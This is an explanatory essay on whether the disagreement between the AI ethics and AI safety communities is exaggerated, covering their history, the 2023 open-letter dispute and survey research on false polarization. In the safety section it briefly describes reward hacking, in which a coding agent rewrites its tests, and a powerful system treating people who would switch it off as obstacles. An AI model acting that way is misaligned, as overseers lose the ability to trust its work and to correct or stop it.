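# False polarization between the AI ethics and AI safety communities

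## Who are the AI ethics and AI safety communities, and what do they accuse each other of?

The AI ethics and AI safety communities are made up of researchers and advocates who want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) but disagree, often in public, about which harms should come first. The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms, which come from AI systems already in use and include discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The AI safety community works mainly on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. Catastrophic risk includes existential risk, which threatens humanity's survival or its lasting control of its own future.

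Some observers think the AI ethics and AI safety communities agree more than either believes. Social psychologists call it false polarization when people perceive a larger gap between two groups' opinions than the groups' own answers would show. Whether the term fits this case depends partly on who belongs to each community and what they have said about each other.

### The AI ethics community

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems that companies and public bodies had already deployed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to research on face-analysis software whose error rates differed by race and gender, on a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for treatment, and on discrimination in web search. Besides computer science, the field draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. *Bridging the Gap in the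 Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) identifies its two largest conferences as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both founded in 2018. Well-known organisations include the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

A biased hiring system is a typical problem for AI ethics researchers. To rank new applicants, a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions. If managers used to prefer men, the model will tend to give lower scores to CVs with features that are more common among women, even when the data doesn't include the applicants' sex. An ethics researcher might submit pairs of applications that differ only in such a feature and compare the scores. The researcher will usually also ask who decided to automate the ranking, whether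 a rejected applicant can contest the result, and who is legally responsible for it.

### The AI safety community

The safety community formed in the early 2000s, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine more intelligent than people could end human history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that philosophical worry into an engineering agenda. The agenda's central term is alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what people want, though people disagree about whose wants count and which ones.

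Effective altruism and longtermism, two ideas from moral philosophy, shaped the AI safety community. Effective altruism is a movement and a line of thought about doing the most good with the resources one has. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive now. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) shows how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions bound people with these convictions into one community. In 2022, grants from the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, also expanded the effective altruist and longtermist communities, until his exchange FTX went bankrupt.

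Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of it appears as preprints and blog posts, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem that researchers built outside universities. This ecosystem includes the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and teams inside the leading AI companies.

The typical AI safety problem is a capable system that pursues a goal nobody intended. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train a system to raise a score that stands in for it. For example, they might reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent could also raise its score by rewriting the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In a programming agent, people can usually find and repair the damage. The argument for catastrophe extends this reasoning to a far more capable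 system with a wrong goal. It would have many more ways to pursue that goal, and anyone trying to switch it off would be an obstacle. Bostrom's illustration is a machine built to make paperclips that turns everything within its reach into paperclips.

Few of the papers that safety researchers publish at conferences are about catastrophe, so an ethics researcher who pictures them writing mostly about extinction is wrong about that part of their work. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers (6.0%) in 2025. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers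 concerned control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These topics probably make up a larger share of safety research as a whole, because much of the work on catastrophe appears in preprints and posts, which conference proceedings don't include.

The two fields also share origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both to technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering.

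### The quarrel of 2023

The two communities were hostile to each other before ChatGPT. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, early 2020) described one camp that called worries about advanced AI overblown and a distraction, and another in which some people thought those worries mattered far more than everything else. Few people outside the field noticed the hostility until March 2023.

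On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI critic Gary Marcus. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

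The text mixed the concerns of both communities. It asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all jobs, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Its policy list contained new regulators, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, labels that show where synthetic content comes from, and public money for technical safety research. Most of these items could have appeared in an AI ethics manifesto.

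The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. This 2021 FAccT paper on the harms of large language models, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author, is one of the best-known works in AI ethics, and the dispute over it ended Gebru's employment at Google. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set out priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Gebru criticised the letter on Twitter, and Bender called some of its claims "unhinged".

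Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper for one sentence did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. Another cited researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose position fits neither camp, also complained. She had co-written a paper, published at AIES, arguing that current AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do this.

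Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention present harms, but the press release called it crucial to address the damage people were already feeling.

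The editors of *Nature* answered in June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk fearmongering and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's centre for existential risk and a signatory of the pause letter, wrote a rebuttal. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) relies on the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Anyone who ignores the risk of extinction must therefore be very sure that it won't happen, and Price saw no sign that the editors had the expertise to be that sure. He also asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since the same institutions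 will have to govern both.

### What each side holds against the other

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the accusations most fully. Critics on the ethics side first object to the safety side's evidence. They say that safety researchers take the industry's hype at face value, never explain step by step how an AI system would cause extinction, and assign probabilities to events for which no data exist. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, similarly warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science".

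Critics also complain that safety researchers are mostly white, male, affluent and educated at elite universities, and so poorly placed to speak for humanity. Some add that the well-off fear extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them, and a few trace the whole safety agenda to eugenics. Another complaint, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention or money away from present harms. Some grievances are personal, as ethics researchers remember struggling for funding or losing jobs after raising concerns, sometimes at companies that now spend heavily on alignment.

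Silva and Oduro were still making this complaint in November 2026. They argue that whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or mere "bias" depends on who is harmed and has little to do with severity. They counted eight safety papers that mentioned race, none of which named Black communities. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, regardless of label, and found only three that described racial harm in safety vocabulary.

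Safety researchers mostly complain that critics dismiss their concerns. They say that these critics rule out uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, even though capabilities are growing unpredictably and nobody has a method for ensuring that an advanced system's goals match human ones. They think that fixing only today's algorithms would leave this larger danger in place. They resent critics who use words such as "fetish" and "fearmongering" instead of arguments, or who dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". Some say that raising the subject in good faith has harmed them professionally. Roytburg and Miller add the practical objection that calls for justice or inclusion, however worthy, may give engineers too little guidance on how to change a model's training.

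An inventory like this shows that someone made each accusation, but not how many people share it. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, which makes counting even harder. A few prominent, angry people could have made most of the accusations on the list.

Some of the accusations are about what the other community believes, so a survey could check them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention two in circulation: that safety practitioners are all committed to strong longtermism, and that ethics researchers deny AI's capabilities.

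### Why some call it a false binary

Bristow and colleagues regard the picture of two opposed camps as a caricature, and they first object to the labels. Calling discrimination and inequality "near-term" is inaccurate because they will not pass soon, and the label can imply that people who work on them are short-sighted. "Long-term" is wrong for loss of control if it could do serious damage within a decade, and the term flatters those who use it. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side when longtermism is itself an ethical doctrine. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that someone the police wrongly arrest on an algorithm's advice has no safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, likewise argue against a sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic and other risks.

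Prunkl and Whittlestone showed what the time labels hide. People who say "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate matters:

- how advanced the AI system is
- how far in the future its effects lie
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they are

How soon an AI system arrives and how long its effects last are both matters of degree, and they can vary independently. Present-day algorithms, for example, might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. A researcher who thinks in two camps can easily overlook this long-term effect of a near-term system.

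They also give an example of the labels causing a clear misreading. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was to work on now.

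The groups also overlap, and Bristow and colleagues call them "two overlapping communities" in their published abstract. They report that people in both want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, and think that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously. Some people make the other side's case in public. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a piece for *TIME*, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued that present harms deserve attention too.

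People within each community also disagree with one another. Some people work on present harms because they think advanced AI is far off, and others because they consider today's injustices as important as any future danger. In the safety community, a commenter on the forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* described an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who do not, and thought it should dissolve.

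Two camps may also be too few. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people count alignment as a third, and the essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* also counts three. Bristow and colleagues list accelerationists, open-source developers, security professionals and investors, among others, and observe that people on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI.

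None of them denies that the two communities really differ in their values and forecasts. But Bristow and colleagues say that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and that people who reject bridge-building are probably a minority. They based both judgements on their reading of the debate and did not poll the people in it.

### Three claims to test

Calling the polarization false involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the communities' views are closer than their public quarrel suggests. To test it, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions and measure the actual gap between their average answers. The second is that members of each community overestimate this gap. Testing this also requires asking each group to guess the other's answers, then comparing the perceived gap with the actual one. The third is that the error has consequences,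 so that people who learned the true figures would cooperate more or back different policies. This claim could be false even if the first two are true, because two groups may misjudge each other badly and still stay apart over money, past conflicts or a disagreement that remains after the correction.

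## What is false polarization, and how is it measured?

To measure false polarization, researchers subtract the actual gap between two groups' average answers from the perceived gap, which is the distance between people's guesses at those averages:

false polarization = perceived gap − actual gap

A positive result means that people overestimate the distance between the groups, and a negative result means that they underestimate it.

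### A worked example

Suppose researchers ask members of the AI ethics and AI safety communities to rate how strongly they support rules against loss of control, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). They then ask the safety members to guess each community's average rating.

| | Actual average | Safety members' guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety community | 85 | 90 | 5 too high |
| Ethics community | 60 | 35 | 25 too low |
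| Gap | 25 | 55 | 30 too wide |

The safety members overestimate the gap by 30 points. Five of those points come from misjudging their own side and 25 from misjudging the ethics community. The 25-point error also crosses the middle of the scale, so safety members think the ethics community opposes the rules when it mildly supports them. The ethics members' guesses would need a separate calculation and might be more accurate.

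Errors about the two groups can also cancel out. If the safety members had guessed 70 and 45, both guesses would have been 15 points too low, but the perceived gap would have matched the actual gap of 25. False polarization would then be zero, because the formula measures only errors in the perceived gap.

### Related ideas

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between groups. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other side. A safety researcher could know the ethics community's average view exactly and still dislike its members because of an argument on Twitter. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) distinguishes dislike from the distance between groups' views, but adds that exaggerating this distance intensifies resentment even when the real divisions are moderate.

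A meta-perception is a belief about what the other group thinks of one's own. *Why partisans feel hated* (2024) examines one kind, the animosity that Democrats and Republicans each believe the other party feels towards them. An ethics researcher may wrongly believe that safety researchers find her work trivial, even if she knows precisely which AI rules they support. According to *Computational and neurocognitive approaches to the political brain*, the psychologists Lees and Cikara use "false polarization" for errors about how groups perceive each other, which are errors of meta-perception. But researchers who study opinions on issues generally use the term as the formula defines it.

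Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view but each thinks the others hold a different one, often because nobody voices their doubts. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* (2024) describes work by You and Lee in which partisans felt pressure from their own side to hate the opposing party more than most of them personally wanted to. The safety members' 5-point error about their own community is a mild form of pluralistic ignorance.

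The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinion. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* (2024), a study in Israel, tested for it by asking people what percentages of the population supported and opposed the reform. This effect can hide false polarization. A safety researcher who assumes that everyone thinks roughly as she does will guess that the average view among ethics researchers is close to hers, and so underestimate the gap between the two communities. She can also show both false consensus and false polarization if she believes that most of the field agrees with her and that the few who don't are extremists.

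### Abortion and Howard Beach

*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) is the founding study of false polarization. The researchers began with abortion. In the summer of 1989, when several abortion cases were pending before the US Supreme Court, they recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life participants from campus groups at Stanford. Each participant read about six women who had decided to have an abortion, for reasons ranging from rape to a threatened career, and rated how much sympathy they felt. The participants then guessed how typical partisans on each side would answer. The two groups' actual ratings differed by 2.0 points, but pro-choice participants guessed a difference of 3.3 points and pro-life participants guessed 3.7. Both groups underestimated the pro-life group's sympathy.

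In a second questionnaire, the researchers asked 66 strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life students in a psychology class what would happen if the courts restricted abortion. Every pro-choice student expected more women to die from illegal abortions, and 82% of the pro-life students agreed. The pro-choice students had guessed that only 25% would. Neither side exaggerated the disagreement on two other questions, whether restrictions would lead to wider use of birth control and whether they would lead to the adoption of most unwanted babies. The actual gap on these questions averaged 37 percentage points, and both sides guessed slightly less.

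The second dispute concerned a death in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York in 1986. A passing car killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he ran from a group of white pursuers. Robinson and colleagues gave a one-page account of the case to 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students. The students rated how true they found statements about the case, such as that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic. They also guessed the average ratings given by the liberals and by the conservatives. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (most favourable to the pursuers) to 100 (most favourable to Griffith).

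| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 |
| Liberals' guess | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Conservatives' guess | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Neutrals' guess | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the averages shown because of rounding.)

All three groups thought the gap was more than four times as wide as it was. All 20 conservatives were less favourable to the pursuers than any of the three groups had guessed the average conservative would be. The neutral students exaggerated the gap at least as much as the partisans did, so people don't need to take a side to make this error.

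Splitting the error as in the worked example shows that both groups misjudged the conservatives more than the liberals. The liberals' error of about 28 points consisted of 6 points about their own side and 22 about conservatives. Of the conservatives' 27 points, 17 were about their own side. A researcher who had asked only the liberals would have concluded that people mainly misjudge their opponents. Robinson and colleagues thought the pattern might be peculiar to Stanford, a mostly liberal campus, or that "conservative" might cover a wider range of views.

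The samples were small, and all the participants were students. Robinson and colleagues acknowledged that student partisans may be more moderate than partisans elsewhere. If participants based their guesses on activists they had seen on television, they may have been roughly right about those activists and wrong only about their classmates.

### Four decades of election surveys

Other researchers found exaggerated gaps in other disputes, such as the one between supporters and opponents of affirmative action (Sherman, Nelson and Ross, 2003). But most of these studies relied on students or easily recruited volunteers. *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) instead used the American National Election Study, which surveys nationally representative samples. The paper used answers from 1968 to 2008 on ten issues, including defence spending,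 health insurance and the role of women. Each analysis included between 10,473 and 21,602 respondents.

Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale for each issue, then placed the Democratic and Republican parties on the same scale. Westfall and colleagues took the difference between the two party placements as the perceived gap. They took the actual gap as the difference between the average position of respondents who called themselves Democrats and that of respondents who called themselves Republicans.

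They reported the results as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The actual gaps were medium on most of the ten issues, while the perceived gaps were large on all of them and often twice the actual ones. The exaggeration is somewhat smaller in scale points, where their statistical model implies an average actual gap of about 0.8 and a perceived gap of about 1.4. The ratio of perceived to actual gaps is probably higher in *d* because respondents agreed more about where the parties stood than about the issues themselves, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger number.

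The actual and perceived gaps between the parties both nearly doubled between 1968 and 2008, and the difference between the two gaps stayed about the same. Americans were right that the parties were moving apart, but they overestimated the distance throughout.

Westfall and colleagues also used Independents, who belong to neither party, as a baseline. Democrats and Republicans placed their own party slightly further from the centre than Independents did, and the opposing party much further. The second difference was about four times as large as the first. This pattern is closer to the worked example than the Howard Beach results are. The exaggeration in the national survey was also much milder than the fourfold exaggeration at Stanford, so neither ratio is a good guide to how far AI researchers might misjudge each other.

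### Picturing the leaders

One possible flaw in the election survey is that respondents guessed the position of "the Democratic Party", but Westfall and colleagues compared those guesses with the views of ordinary Democrats. A respondent who pictured a senator might have guessed that senator's position correctly and still been counted as wrong. Similarly, someone asked about the typical AI safety researcher might think of Eliezer Yudkowsky, or of Timnit Gebru if asked about the typical AI ethics researcher.

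Westfall and colleagues tested this with 270 people recruited online. They asked different respondents about the parties, everyone who identifies with a party, strong identifiers, or party officials. The perceived gap was 1.86 points for the parties and 1.74 for everyone who identifies with one, a difference that could be due to chance. For officials it was only 1.46. So respondents' answers about the parties can't be explained by their taking "the party" to mean its officials.

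Respondents may still have been picturing activists under every wording. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, found that when people are asked about "Democrats" or "the Republican Party", they think of highly engaged ideologues. Asking about a "typical" member may not prevent this. Robinson and colleagues warned that some people take "typical" to mean the purest example of a group. To avoid this, they asked participants in the Howard Beach study to guess the average of fellow participants who had placed themselves near one end of a liberal–conservative scale, but the exaggeration remained.

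Another remedy is to make people think about more than one member of a group. *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes* (Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, 2024) reports five studies with 9,405 American adults on abortion, border control and gun control. Participants placed 20 tokens along an 11-point scale to show where 20 Democrats would stand, and did the same for 20 Republicans. They tended to place the extreme tokens first and the moderate ones later. A person asked for a single number probably stops after thinking of the extreme examples.

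In one study, Dias and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to place tokens or to give a single number for each party. Depending on the issue, the perceived gap was 5.7 to 6.4 points among those who gave single numbers and 4.8 to 5.2 among those who placed tokens, while the actual gap was 3.0 to 3.7. Using tokens reduced the exaggeration by more than a third. In another study, with 2,069 people chosen to resemble the adult population, the token guesses about the average partisan were close to correct. Both results fit Dias and colleagues' conclusion that earlier findings may be partly an artefact of measurement.

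Their participants made a larger mistake about the spread of opinion within each party, which they underestimated by more than half, for their own party as well as the other. Some researchers include this error in the definition of false polarization. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as seeing other groups as both more extreme and less diverse than they are. By that definition, safety researchers could be right about the ethics community's average view and still be wrong about the community, if they believed that all its members thought alike. The subtraction formula would miss this error, so researchers also have to ask participants about the spread.

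### Guessing

Many people have never considered what the average member of another group believes, but they will still give a number when a researcher asks. Westfall and colleagues noted that respondents may just put one party on each side of the midpoint. On a 0–100 scale, that habit could produce guesses of 25 and 75 on almost any issue. The 50-point gap would show only that the respondent knew which party was on which side.

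Researchers can also make guesswork look like exaggeration by discarding respondents who put the groups in the wrong order. Suppose the actual gap is 5 points. Half the respondents guess 25, and the other half put the groups in the wrong order, 15 points apart. The average guess is then 5, which is correct, but discarding the second half raises it to 25. Westfall and colleagues discarded respondents who reversed the parties on most issues, but these were only 4.9% of the total, too few to explain the exaggeration they found.

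Research suggests that people often guess when they answer factual questions. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap?*, found that the usual format of commercial polls inflates the gap between American partisans' factual beliefs by 40%, partly because it draws answers from people who don't know. Researchers can reduce this by offering a "don't know" option. To test whether someone holds a belief at all, repeating a question works better than asking how sure they are. *Measuring Misperceptions* reports that people who denied that global temperatures had risen often gave a different answer when asked again, even if they had claimed to be completely certain.

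Researchers can also pay for accurate answers, which gives people a reason to think harder and to stop using the survey to make the other side look bad. In the token task, payment made some of the guessed averages less extreme but did not change the guessed spread. In *Do you really believe that?* (2024), people on both sides of a political divide were paid to judge real-world data accurately. Payment brought the two sides' own judgements closer together, but each side still expected the other to answer in line with its public positions. This is some evidence that people's exaggerated estimates of the gap are sincere. In *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes*, Lelkes names inattention as another cause of inflated estimates. Payment cannot keep everyone attentive, so a study should also include questions that catch careless respondents.

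### Uneven use of the scale

Two people with the same opinion may mark 70 and 90 on the same scale. If such differences are random, they largely average out. But if people choose cautious numbers for themselves and extreme ones for groups, the perceived gap grows without anyone holding a false belief. Some respondents may also see everything in extremes.

Westfall and colleagues could partly rule out the possibility that some respondents just tend to pick the ends of the scale, because they compared each respondent's answers across issues. That tendency would have widened the perceived gap on every issue alike, but the same person perceived a wider gap on issues where their own opinion was more extreme.

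The labels on a scale can also mean different things to different people. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) notes that the points on a left–right scale do not have the same meaning in every country. In a survey about AI, "loss of control" might suggest a runaway machine to a safety researcher and an unaccountable company to an ethics researcher. Their ratings would then measure support for different rules.

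Asking about concrete proposals reduces both problems. Researchers could ask respondents whether a developer should need a licence to train a model above a stated size, and then what percentage of each community would agree. Robinson and colleagues used this format with the psychology class and still found large errors. Dias and colleagues point out, however, that percentages do not measure how strongly people hold a view, so a study may need a scale as well.

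These precautions don't help if the people whose answers produce the actual averages differ from the people respondents have in mind when they guess. If mostly moderates from each AI community answer a survey, the measured gap will be too small, and accurate guesses about the whole community will look exaggerated. To address this, researchers can recruit from a full list of conference authors or staff, report how many declined, and ask participants to guess the answers of the people who took part.

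## Why do people misjudge those they disagree with?

Poor survey questions explain only part of the exaggeration, so people must also have mistaken ideas about their opponents. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several causes, which can operate at the same time. Each would produce a different pattern of errors, which a survey of AI researchers could test for.

### Naive realism

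Naive realism is the assumption that one sees the world as it is. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described it in 1996 as three connected beliefs:

- I see the world objectively.
- Reasonable people who have the same information will agree with me.
- Anyone who still disagrees must be ignorant, irrational or biased.

A 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton shows how easily people expect others to share their perceptions. She asked participants to tap the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only 2.5% of the songs. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and didn't account for the listeners hearing only taps.

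Robinson and colleagues explain how naive realism can lead people to underestimate their differences from others, as Newton's tappers did, or to overestimate them, as people in a political dispute tend to do. Once people know that their opponents disagree, they conclude that ideology has distorted the opponents' reading of the facts. They then expect the opponents to take the ideological line on every question, without doubts. In the abortion and Howard Beach studies, participants thought that ideology had influenced their own views less than those of either their opponents or others on their own side. This may be why the conservative students at Stanford misjudged other conservatives as well as liberals.

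People also find it hard to see their own biases. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on traits such as considerateness, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves. Even so, 63% called their ratings objective, and another 13% thought they had been too modest. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) connects this habit of seeing bias only in others to naive realism.

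People on both sides of a dispute seem to believe their own side is more objective. In *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross followed supporters of both US candidates through the 2016 debates and found this belief to a similar degree in both groups. Experimental evidence also suggests that the belief worsens conflict. In *When disagreement gets ugly*, participants prompted to see an adversary as biased chose more hostile responses.

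In the AI dispute, naive realism would lead each community to attribute its own views to evidence and the other's to hype, money or ideology. Many of the accusations that Bristow and colleagues collected fit this description, but such accusations can be correct. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may really be biased. Naive realism would explain only why people make the accusation too readily.

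### Misread motives

People may also mistake what their opponents value. Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006), in *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, asked 125 pro-choice and 74 pro-life students at the University of Iowa to rate four values from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly in favour). Two were typical pro-choice values (women's reproductive rights and freedom from government interference) and two were typical pro-life values (human life and a moral code of sexual conduct). The students also guessed how a typical opponent would rate each value.

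| Values | Group | Group's own average | Opponents' guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice | Pro-choice students | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Pro-choice | Pro-life students | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Pro-life | Pro-choice students | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Pro-life | Pro-life students | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The students made their largest errors when guessing how much their opponents supported the values that mattered most to the students themselves. Pro-life students thought that pro-choice students slightly opposed pro-life values, but pro-choice students clearly supported them. On one of these values, human life, the pro-choice average was 3.9, but pro-life students guessed 0.9. Both groups were better at guessing how much their opponents cared about the opponents' own main values.

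Chambers and colleagues think that people understand a dispute mainly through their own values. A pro-choice student, for example, sees the abortion debate as being about women's freedom, so she infers that pro-life students oppose that freedom. It doesn't occur to her that they may value it but rank the life of the fetus above it. People may make a similar mistake about affirmative action. Sherman and colleagues cite the sociologist Lawrence Bobo, who observed that supporters see opponents as reactionaries who want to keep minorities out of universities, while opponents see supporters as willing to sacrifice fairness. Yet opponents describe themselves as defenders of a colour-blind ideal.

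A second study by Chambers and colleagues, with 88 students, gave weaker support. Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about public education and reducing inequality, but were nearly right about Republicans' support for crime prevention and a strong military. The difference between Republicans' errors on the two kinds of value could have been due to chance. Students who supported neither party did not exaggerate the gap at all, whereas neutral students in the Howard Beach study had exaggerated it as much as partisans. The two studies had small samples and asked very different questions, so they can't settle whether neutral people usually exaggerate the gap.

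Applied to AI, this account implies that people in each community would be most wrong about how much the other community shares their own main concern. An ethics researcher might infer that someone who studies extinction doesn't mind discrimination. A safety researcher might infer that someone who objects to talk of extinction doesn't mind losing control of AI. A survey to test this would have to ask people both to rate the importance of each harm and to rank the harms. If the communities gave similar ratings but different rankings, they would mainly disagree about priorities. That disagreement can still be serious when a funder has money for only one project.

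### Projecting one's own extremity

People with strong opinions may assume that everyone else's are equally strong. This is different from the false consensus effect, in which people assume that others agree with them. Someone who passionately supports a law may well know that many people oppose it, but wrongly imagine that they oppose it just as passionately. She therefore thinks both sides are more extreme, and further apart, than they are.

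The best evidence comes from the American election surveys. Westfall and colleagues found that people with stronger party loyalties and more extreme opinions perceived a wider gap between the parties. This fits projection, but causation could also run the other way, since people who believe their opponents are extreme may adopt more extreme positions in response.

Campaigners perceive larger gaps than students do. Chambers and colleagues gave their abortion questionnaire to 361 members of pro-choice advocacy groups. On pro-choice values, these members placed themselves 6.3 points from the typical pro-life person, compared with 4.8 points among the pro-choice students. About half of the extra distance came from the campaigners' stronger support for those values, and the rest came from their lower guesses about their opponents' support. Chambers and colleagues concluded that commitment may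 make misperception worse, but they didn't survey any pro-life campaigners, and the pro-choice campaigners may have been thinking of them when they guessed.

If AI researchers assume that others' views are as extreme as their own, those who think extinction is nearly certain and those who think the idea is absurd should misjudge others more than people with moderate views do. This matters to journalists and researchers who study the dispute, because the people most willing to describe the divide in public may also be the most likely to exaggerate it.

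### Hearing mostly from the loudest

Even people without strong opinions can form a wrong impression from an unrepresentative sample. People with the strongest views are likely to post more often, and journalists have reason to quote the sharpest remarks. Readers later remember these examples and treat them as typical. In the study by Dias and colleagues, participants placed their tokens in an order consistent with this last step.

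News about polarization can lead people to overestimate it. Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) ran experiments in which Americans read news stories that portrayed the public as deeply divided. The stories made readers see the public as more polarized and dislike the other party more, but they also made readers' own positions more moderate.

A person's contacts are another biased sample, because people tend to associate with others like themselves (homophily). *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) tested this effect in simulated networks of 1,000 people, two thirds of whom supported climate policy. The simulations varied how strongly supporters and opponents associated with their own side, then added biased media. In every arrangement, moderate media bias was enough to make the simulated people misjudge support by 25 to 30 percentage points, about as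 much as real people do. This shows that skewed exposure could produce errors of this size, but doesn't establish that it causes the real ones. The simulations also modelled misjudgments of how many people support a policy, whereas false polarization is an exaggeration of the gap between two groups.

Many ethics researchers may know the safety community mainly from open letters and headlines about extinction, and many safety researchers may know their critics from hostile posts. If so, people who rely on social media should overestimate the gap between the communities more than people who read the other side's papers or work with its members. Comparing these groups would not prove that exposure was responsible, because people who already see the other side as reasonable may be more willing to work with it. Researchers could test the effect of exposure by randomly assigning participants to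 read either a sample of viral posts or a representative set of statements.

### The devil shift

Political scientists have studied misjudgement among people whose job is to influence policy. In a 1987 study of a conflict over land use around Lake Tahoe, Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin introduced the term "devil shift" for the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are.

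They argue that opponents seem more powerful than they are mainly because people remember defeats more vividly than victories, and most political groups lose more often than they win. Opponents seem more malicious than they are because people find it hard to think well of both themselves and those they oppose. Leaders also have a motive to encourage both errors, because a dangerous enemy helps to unite and mobilise members.

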